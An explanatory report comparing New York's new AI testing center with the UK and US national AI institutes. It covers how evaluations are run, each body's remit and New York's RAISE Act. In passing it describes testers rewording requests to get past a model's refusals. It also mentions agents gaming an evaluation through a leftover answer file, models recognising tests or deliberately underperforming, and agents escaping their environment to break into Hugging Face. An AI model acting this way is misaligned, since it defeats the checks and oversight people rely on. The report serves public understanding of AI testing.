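# New York's AI testing center compared with the US and UK national AI institutes

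## What public testing of AI models involves

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. Its job includes testing advanced AI models independently of the companies that build them. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on November 10, 2026. The UK and US governments already do such testing through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

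All three are concerned mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), in force from January 1, 2027, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies offer most frontier models as a service, keeping the model on their own computers while customers send inputs and read outputs. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the model's trained parameters (its "weights"), so anyone with enough computing power can run, inspect and alter it. Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, but only the developer can give testers access to a closed model that is not yet on sale.

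### Why governments test models themselves

Developers test their own models and publish results, often at length. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the fullest early case for governments testing models as well. Developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, so it was hard to compare companies' results. Companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems internally, and nobody outside could verify them. Some tests also require information that governments keep secret, such as tests of whether a model would really help someone build a weapon. To write sensible rules for AI, a government also has to understand the technology better than it can from reading company reports.

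Companies also have an incentive to stop looking for problems a little early, even if everyone involved is honest, because a bad result can delay a product that was expensive to train. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework". Hochul made the same point three years later, when she said, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," as quoted by a local news site in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

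These arguments apply to some public bodies more than others. Any competent outsider can provide a common standard for comparison or check a company's figures. The argument from secret knowledge supports a national institute with links to the security services much more than it supports a university center.

A developer knows its model better than an outside tester does and usually has more computing power and more time with it, so an outside test is not necessarily better than the developer's own. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its protections work. The UK institute would therefore not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

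ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares AI testing with car safety testing. The federal road-safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI testing differs in that a model's score depends heavily on the tester's skill, whereas a concrete wall gives much the same result whoever builds it.

### One evaluation, step by step

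An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. The following example and its numbers are invented. A public body wants to test a new model on 50 computer-security tasks. The model will be tested as an agent, meaning that software lets it act on its own over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer.

The team first chooses a specific risk to test. "Cyberattacks" is far too broad, so the team asks whether this agent could, without expert help, break into the kind of badly maintained network that a small company runs. The team also writes down what score would worry it before running the test, because it is too easy to explain away any result afterward.

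Next, the testing team turns the risk into tasks. Each is a simulated computer or network with a planted flaw and a hidden string of characters, which the agent should be able to read only by exploiting the flaw. Human specialists try the tasks first, so the team knows whether each takes a professional twenty minutes or two days. The tasks have to be new, since published ones and their solutions may be in the model's training data. Other risks are harder to turn into tasks. No responsible tester will have a model direct the making of a real pathogen, so biology tests rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory work. Testers can also measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools. NIST's draft guidance on evaluating uplift is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

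The team must then obtain the model. It could download an open-weight model, or pay to use a closed one once it is on sale. In this case, the developer agrees to pre-deployment testing, which means evaluation before the public can use the model, and supplies a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The team records exactly which version it received, because developers keep changing models before and after release, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

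In the first run, the agent solves 14 of 50 tasks, or 28%. The team reads the logs of the 36 failures. In 13 of them the agent ran out of the steps it was allowed, and in 11 it lacked a standard tool that any human attacker would have installed. The other 12 look like real failures. The team raises the step limit, adds the tool, rewrites the instructions and runs everything again, and the agent solves 34 tasks.

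Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, time and sometimes further training. The score more than doubled between the two runs, though the model and the tasks were the same. A body that had stopped at 28% would have published a falsely reassuring figure, and readers could not have told from the figure that it was wrong. Elicitation also has no natural end, so someone with six months may find a better set-up than the testers found in two weeks.

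The number of attempts matters in the same way. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A real attacker can usually try again, but the example allows only one attempt per task, so its score can understate what a persistent attacker could do.

The team first counts a run as a success if the agent produced the hidden string. It then reads the logs of the successes and finds three in which the agent never exploited the flaw, but came across the string in a file that someone had left behind when setting up the test. The team stops counting those three as successes, which leaves 31 of 50, or 62%. The US body, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (a recent name, explained below), has published a research post on this sort of problem,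 "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Where a task has no single right answer, people or another model must do the grading, and their mistakes affect the score too.

If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of a much larger set of similar ones, the agent's 62% score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/50), or about 0.069, where p is the proportion of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a range of about 49% to 75% for the agent's success rate on such tasks. The team would need 200 tasks to halve that range.

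Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose last year's model solved 25 of the 50 tasks, so the new one scored 12 points higher. If the models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points, and the improvement could be luck. Comparing their results task by task can reduce that margin. If the new model solved seven tasks that the old one failed, and failed one that the old one solved, the margin would be about 11 points, making the improvement a borderline finding.

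The uncertainty in a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it covers only these 50 tasks, the only source of chance is the model's variation from run to run, which repeated runs will reduce. Repeated runs help little in measuring how well the model breaks into computers in general, because the main limit is then the number and variety of tasks. NIST AI 800-3, a technical document, therefore recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyze results. A statistical model doesn't account for errors from poor elicitation or a badly chosen set of tasks, which can easily be larger in practice.

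The last step is to write the report. A useful report gives the version of the model, the tools and time it had, the number of attempts, the score with its interval, the results the testers threw out, and how human specialists did on the same tasks. Testers keep some details private, because future models could learn the answers from published tasks, and people could use a detailed account of a successful attack to repeat it. Someone other than the testers has to decide whether 62% is too high for the model to go on sale.

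### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

The score of 31 out of 50 tasks measures the agent's capability. To measure it, the testers gave the agent as much help as they could and used a version that does not refuse requests. The score is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an ordinary customer asked the finished product to break into a network.

That question is about safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. The team puts the same 50 requests to the version the public will get, and it refuses 48. Then two testers spend a week rewording the requests and find one way to disguise them that gets the model to comply with 40. An average refusal rate means little against an adversary who needs only one wording that works. It is more useful to know how long the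 testers needed, how much skill it took, and whether the developer could fix the weakness. In 2023 the UK government said the safeguards of the time could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems.

Tests of tendency, or propensity, measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The team might tell the agent to repair a company's broken backups on a network where the quickest way to finish is to use a colleague's password without permission. If the agent never takes the password in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate after no events in n trials at about 3/n. At that rate, an agent that does a million jobs a day would commit 10,000 thefts a day.

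More runs would lower that ceiling, but they would not help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models can recognize a test from tidy file names, implausible companies or temptations that are a little too convenient. If the agent left the password alone because the scenario looked staged, the 300 clean runs are not evidence of how it would behave on a real network. Awareness can also invalidate a capability test if the model deliberately underperforms.

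How much each test result matters depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a dangerously capable model on its own computers, behind strong safeguards, can watch for misuse and fix safeguards that fail. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For an open-weight model, the capability result therefore matters most.

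### The three testing bodies

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the UK institute in a speech on October 26, 2023 (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). It opened as the AI Safety Institute on November 2, the closing day of the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team about four months old, and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised work on every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be true only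 if social harms had never been a large part of the work, and Hogarth did say that security had been the focus from the start.

The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST during the Bletchley summit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to November 1, a day before the British institute's launch. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security.

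On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's preferred term, as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October 12, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the US body had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of tasks on NIST's page is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the body's published evaluations carry its previous name, CAISI.

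The purpose of New York's center has shifted since the state first announced it in January 2026, with a large private gift. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, a page written before the launch, describes a hub for ethical AI research serving the whole state university system. By November, the emphasis had moved to testing. Hochul's office now lists independent testing of frontier systems, scientific research and the training of safety experts, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). More than 80 scientists are to take part while staying at their own institutions around the state, so the center is more of a network than a laboratory. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) calls it the first center of its kind in the country. This must mean the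 first run by a state, since CAISI and its predecessor had already been operating for three years.

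## What each body was set up to do

All three bodies have jobs besides testing models. The UK institute does research and briefs ministers, CAISI helps companies write standards, and the New York center is meant to train researchers and help the local economy. A body with limited time tends to do first whatever the people above it ask about most often, so these other jobs affect how much testing gets done. The table gives the three remits as they stood in early December 2026.

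| | UK AISI | CAISI | New York center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Evaluate advanced models, research risks and protections, inform governments | Evaluate American and foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards, act as industry's contact in the federal government | Test frontier models, do basic research, train researchers |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, loss of human control over AI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models | Weak security, manipulation, dangerous output, loss of privacy, harm by autonomous agents |
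| Whom it serves | British ministers and other governments | Federal agencies and American AI companies | State officials, researchers across New York, the Binghamton region |
| Who can change the remit | The responsible minister | The commerce secretary or the president | In practice, the governor and the university |

### The UK institute

In the founding document of November 2023, the UK government told the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on making them safe, and share what it learned with other governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct an AI system or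 switch it off. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator, so it would supply evidence for rules written by others.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in the UK institute's name. The main addition to its work was a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Ministers also wanted the institute to work more closely with the parts of government that handle national security.

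The UK institute kept loss of control in its remit when it dropped bias and freedom of speech, although most people would not call loss of control a security issue. Its 2025 research agenda includes autonomous AI systems, methods for keeping them under control, and AI's power to influence what people believe and do. Most people would count that influence as a social harm. The remit therefore narrowed less than the announcement suggested, and the research agenda is a better guide to it than the institute's name.

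The UK institute serves governments and describes its mission as giving them a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Ministers created it inside a government department and later renamed it, both without an act of Parliament. A future minister could also remove a risk from the institute's list without one.

### The US center

The US body's remit has changed more. In November 2023 the Commerce Department asked the original AI Safety Institute to promote standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute was also to provide test environments where researchers could study new risks and address "known impacts", a phrase broad enough to cover discrimination or misinformation.

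Howard Lutnick's June 2025 list of CAISI's duties, still in force, makes it "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. CAISI reaches voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for back doors and other covert behavior. It develops evaluation methods with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It represents the United States abroad to guard against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

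The US institute's move from safety to standards thus removed content authentication and the open-ended interest in known harms from its remit. It added foreign competition, foreign influence and a diplomatic role. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks remained unchanged.

Covert, malicious behavior appears only in the list's item on adversaries' systems, though an American model could also behave this way, either because someone planted the behavior or because it emerged in training. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to test American models for it, but the list does not require such tests.

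A second difficulty is that CAISI serves two parties whose interests sometimes conflict. Federal agencies want to know which models are dangerous, while the companies want a friendly office in Washington and an ally against foreign regulators. Serving the companies arguably helps CAISI serve the agencies, since companies are more willing to show their models to an office that also helps them. But it also gives CAISI a reason to word bad results softly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

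Commerce secretaries and the president made these changes without an act of Congress. In October 2026 Reuters reported that officials from the agency were moving to the White House, which would put some of the people who know most about testing closer to the president, regardless of the agency's listed tasks.

### New York: from research center to testing center

Hochul first presented the New York center on January 21, 2026, as a home for basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), an announcement by the state university system, it was also meant to attract AI talent to New York and help Hochul double SUNY's research. She said it would give people confidence in how AI is developed and used, "particularly in public sector applications", which suggests that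 she was thinking of state agencies' software at least as much as frontier models. SUNY quoted nine people and its own board of trustees, but only Tom Secunda, the Bloomberg co-founder who led the donors, mentioned testing. He wanted research that could "test systems, measure performance, and explain how advanced models behave".

Binghamton's own plans from before the launch were much the same. In Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the center has four "pillars":

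- safety and security, including protection against misuse
- transparency and interpretability, which means explaining how AI systems reach their results
- "repeatable science", meaning standards and shared data that let other scientists reproduce research done with AI
- values alignment, which covers ethical guidelines for AI systems and fail-safes against harmful behavior

Binghamton University gave five examples of existing faculty research. They included detecting AI-generated content, reducing clickbait, studying how cyberbullying spreads, and building service robots for people with impaired vision. Only one of the five, Zhaohan Xi's work on making large AI models more secure and reliable, comes close to what a frontier testing team would do. On another page, the university listed three main focuses for the center, the second of which was to recruit and keep top talent at Binghamton.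 This was a reasonable, ordinary plan for a university research center, but it was not a plan for a testing body.

By November 10, descriptions of the center had begun to put testing first. "They'll independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems," Hochul said, as quoted in News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Spangler's report also listed testing first among the center's three jobs. According to CBS News, the center will examine whether AI systems are safe and secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

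According to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026), the center had also become a statewide network, and its researchers will share the computers of Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership. Both interim leaders come from private universities elsewhere in the state. Jeannette Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research, and Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's technology campus in New York City.

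Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) says the center will "employ" the scientists, but that seems to be loose wording. If they stay on at their own institutions, most will presumably answer to a department head at Columbia or Rochester, not to anyone in Binghamton. That arrangement brings in expertise that no single campus has, but the center may have to request testing work that an ordinary employer could assign.

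The research areas are wide. The state plans a national recruiting effort, and the fields reported in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* include:

- the mathematical foundations of AI and its limits
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- the behavior of complex systems that can act on their own
- hardware security and privacy
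- how models work inside, and how to align their behavior with intended goals
- the use of AI in scientific research and biosecurity

Evaluation is not on the list of fields, though the center plans to develop tools, measurements and standards for assessing advanced systems. The state may expect all these specialists to do evaluation, but testing frontier models is a separate specialty with its own engineering. An expert in formal verification will not necessarily be good at getting an agent to show its full ability on a simulated network. The center also plans to pursue applications of AI in medicine and infrastructure, which have little to do with testing.

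The co-directors' statements suggest that the center will focus on research into methods. Morrisett gave Hell Gate two examples of its work. One was how to stop AI agents from escaping the closed environments in which people run them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The other was how best to evaluate the safeguards that AI companies put on their models. Wing is interested in how to detect that large groups of agents acting independently are "going to do harm", and how to then prevent it. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) reproduces her remark from Politico. Answers to these questions would help testers, but finding them could take years, during which the center might not test a single commercial model.

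The center may also review the safety frameworks that developers must publish under the RAISE Act, but reports differ on how firm this plan is. Hell Gate wrote that the center's researchers will assess the frameworks, while Politico, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote only that Hochul's office hopes they will. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* says the center is to work "at the state's request" with DIGIT, the state office that administers the law. Reviewing a company's description of its own precautions is useful, and it is much easier to organize than a test because it needs no model and no computing.

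For now, the center's testing mandate consists of a sentence in an announcement. The press reports of the launch and the university's pages don't include a schedule of tests, a list of models, a testing method, a score or finding that would count as worrying, or an explanation of who decides what the center tests first. These gaps are not yet evidence of failure, because the center was less than a month old at the start of December and Hell Gate expected it to begin work only by the new year.

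The governor can change that sentence as easily as she wrote it. In ten months the center went from research on responsible AI to tests of the most powerful systems in the world, and no report of the launch mentions a law that fixes its duties. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reported on November 24 that Hochul plans to make AI regulation a main subject of her State of the State address, the governor's annual speech on the coming year's agenda. The address would be a natural place to give the center a firmer testing duty or four new tasks.

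### Is it the first of its kind?

Many of the accounts call the center a first, but they mean different things by it. In January, SUNY announced "the first-ever independent AI research center at any public university" in the country. In November, News 12 quoted Hochul describing "a first in the nation AI research institute", and Newsroom America described "a first-of-its-kind statewide effort". The technology news site Engadget emphasized that the center "will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word", in a subheading of *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026). Binghamton University's January article, *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026), also calls the center a first, but the university's page about the center calls it only "one of the nation's first centers" for ethical AI research.

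The January claim is the hardest to defend. Since 2016, the University of California, Berkeley, a public university, has had a Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want. Another SUNY campus, the University at Albany, has an AI and society research center, which Binghamton's student newspaper, Pipe Dream, reported on in 2025. The Albany center studies how AI affects public life, culture, ethics and governance, according to the University at Albany's *AI & Society Research Center*, so it does not compete in technical safety research, but it is plainly an AI research center at a public university.

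"One of the nation's first" is a more accurate description than the January claim, which could still be true if "independent" had a special meaning. The obvious meaning is independence from AI companies, which university centers usually have, and Binghamton expects its center to work with industry partners.

The November claim, about a state testing program, holds up better. California is the obvious place to look for a predecessor. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models to set thresholds and audit rules, not run tests, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. CalCompute is much more like Empire AI than like the New York center, because it would give researchers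 computing power and let them decide how to use it.

Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy since 2024. The office can relax certain rules for a company while the state watches how its product performs. This is a kind of trial, usually of a particular service and how to regulate it. The office does not try to find the limits of a frontier model.

Hochul's claim to a first therefore holds in a narrow sense: New York appears to be the first US state to set up a center with the public task of testing frontier models independently of their developers. The center is far from the first at a university to study AI safety. Its claim rests on having been given the task, and another state could still publish a test of a frontier model before New York does.

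### How testing gives way to other work

When a body with several jobs neglects one, usually nobody has decided to drop it. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and the New York center wants to publish a test within six weeks, while the result can still influence people. The test would have to be run by professors and their students at a dozen campuses. The professors have courses to teach and a grant application due in April. The students need papers for their dissertations, and a careful report that a model performed about as expected would do little for them. Everyone agrees that the test is important, but it slips to the summer, after the developer has replaced the model.

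The center's other jobs do not suffer from delay in the same way as testing. A research paper can come out in any month, and it counts toward promotion at the author's university. Training produces graduates whom the center can count in an annual report. Local politicians support economic development. In January the executive of Broome County, which includes Binghamton, told SUNY that the center would create opportunities for students, businesses and the workforce. Testing has no similar group pressing for it, because developers will not complain if it is late and the public is not expecting a report.

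There is a good case for the New York center to put research before testing. Testing methods are still poor, and a center that ran standard tests badly would add little to what CAISI and the UK institute already do. A year or two of research on Morrisett's question about safeguards might be more useful than twenty hurried evaluations. The UK institute does both research and testing, apparently without neglecting either. But its researchers work for a government department, where a minister can ask what they found about a particular model. Nobody outside the New York center yet has a clear right to ask that and get an answer by a set date.

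The early signs in New York are mixed and faint. The center's first public event was an invitation-only meeting in Binghamton from November 12 to 14, just after the launch. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* gives the meeting's purpose as laying the groundwork for research collaboration, training and outside partnerships, and does not mention testing. Afterward the university issued a news item, carried by Targeted News Service, about experts gathering "to sharpen focus" for the center and its "research mission". This publicity did not reflect the governor's new emphasis, but it is weak evidence because university press officers often write this way and the summit page may date from before the launch.

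The center's actions in 2027 will provide better evidence. Job advertisements will be the earliest useful sign. If the center means to test models, it will advertise for engineers to build and run evaluations, on contracts that do not depend on publishing papers. If it advertises only for faculty, it is building a research institute. The choice of a permanent director also matters, especially whether that person will have the authority to tell researchers at other universities to stop their work and test a model.

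The next step would be a published plan that names models, risks and dates. Even a modest plan, such as testing two models a year for one kind of risk, would let outsiders check whether the center did what it said it would. Without a plan, the center can describe any amount of activity as progress. Once reports appear, the time between a model's release and the center's report on it will show whether the center schedules its tests around releases or fits them in around other work. It will also help to know whether the reports cover named commercial models or small research models that happened to be available.

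The national bodies need different checks because a minister or secretary could quietly narrow what they test for, even though testing is unlikely to disappear from their remits altogether. An outsider can compare successive versions of the UK institute's research agenda and ask about any risk that was dropped without explanation. For CAISI, an outsider can compare how much it publishes about American models with how much it publishes about foreign ones. If it reports faults only in foreign models, it has probably stopped looking for them in American models or stopped telling the public what it finds.

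## Legal powers over developers

None of the three testing bodies can order a company to hand over a model, but the governments behind them have powers over developers, which differ considerably. The most useful powers for a tester would be those to require a test, require information or stop a release. The table shows who had each power at the start of December 2026. It includes the European Union for contrast, because the EU's AI law provides for all three.

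| Government | Require a test | Require information | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | No |
| United States | No; early access is voluntary | No general duty on AI developers | In practice yes, through export controls |
| United Kingdom | No | No duty specific to advanced models | No power specific to advanced models |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |

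### What the RAISE Act requires

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under that version, outsiders would have reviewed developers' safety protocols (WXXI News, 2025). The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of serious harm. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have too much discretion over what counted as unreasonable.

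Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. She had complained that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. Before the law took effect, they also removed its ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the closest New York had come to a power to stop a release.

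The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models above the 10^26-operation threshold that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A business that builds products on another company's model has no duties under the act.

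The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
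- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition mostly excludes manipulation and loss of privacy, two of the dangers that the New York center is supposed to examine, so the center will learn little about them from the act's reports.

#### Published documents

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must explain "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and the use of outside assessors. The act sets no minimum for outside assessment, so a company that rarely used outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days of any important change.

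Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this in the model or system cards that many of them already publish.

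According to the act's preamble, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The main change for them is that these documents now have legal consequences. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. The act does not expressly give the state a right to see that version on request.

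#### Reports to the state

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

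The deadline is strict, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

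The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have met this definition, since it caused no known injury and far less than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way just described. Developers could therefore file very few incident reports in the act's first years even if agents misbehave often, so a low count would be poor evidence of safety.

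The quarterly reports may be more valuable. In them, a large developer must give DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Developers use their newest models internally for some time before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders cannot buy access to unreleased models, so these summaries could be the state's only regular source of information about them.

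The summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. A developer can also ask DIGIT to agree to a different schedule, and DWT has already advised companies to consider whether to negotiate less frequent reports. If DIGIT routinely grants such requests, the state will know less about unreleased models than one would expect from the act. Outsiders will have trouble noticing, because DIGIT does not have to publish the schedules.

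#### Registration and penalties

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and the people whom the state can contact. The requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act gives DIGIT no grounds to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus what it owes. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can check whether a developer is missing.

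The larger penalties require a lawsuit by the attorney general. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

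A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They probably worry more about a public lawsuit, with documents produced in court, than about the money.

### Whether New York could add a testing duty

The act's sections on transparency and reporting do not require developers to submit models to the state for testing. The state could try to add that duty by regulation. Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. DWT describes this authority as broad and contrasts it with California, where the responsible agency has no such general power.

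Under the section, DIGIT may also consider adding requirements for reporting or publishing information. The examples given are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is open-ended, but every example concerns information. DIGIT could probably require developers to describe their tests in more detail, or to name their outside evaluators and report how long those evaluators had with the model. A rule requiring developers to hand over the model itself would impose a new kind of duty, and a developer would have a good argument that the legislature never authorized it.

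New York's courts have accepted that sort of argument before. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down an agency's rules on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A testing rule would be even harder to defend because lawmakers dropped outside review from the RAISE Act and are now considering a separate bill to require it. DIGIT does not appear to have issued any rules yet.

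A developer could also commit itself to testing through its own framework, because breaking that framework is a violation. A company that promised there to give the New York center each new model two weeks before release could be penalized if it skipped a test. But it could also delete the promise and publish its reasons within 30 days. Competitors that had never made the promise would face no penalty for skipping tests, which gives every company a reason to promise little. If a company's framework became vaguer about outside testing from one year to the next, that would suggest the enforcement provision is discouraging commitments.

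The act's definition of deploying a model excludes giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer that wants to cooperate can therefore let the center test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

The act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities insofar as they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI completely. The exemptions spare these institutions a developer's duties but give them no rights over developers. The exemptions may be of some practical use in elicitation, where a testing team might train a large open-weight model further. The act counts this additional training toward the 10^26 threshold, so someone could argue that the team's university had become a frontier developer. The university would still be exempt, provided that testing a commercial model for the state counts as academic research.

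### The center, DIGIT and the attorney general

In New York, the center tests models, DIGIT collects the reports, and the attorney general takes developers to court.

DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. On September 21 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, will oversee the rollout of the act as deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, the day Hochul launched the center. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized incident information and any changes to the law it recommends.

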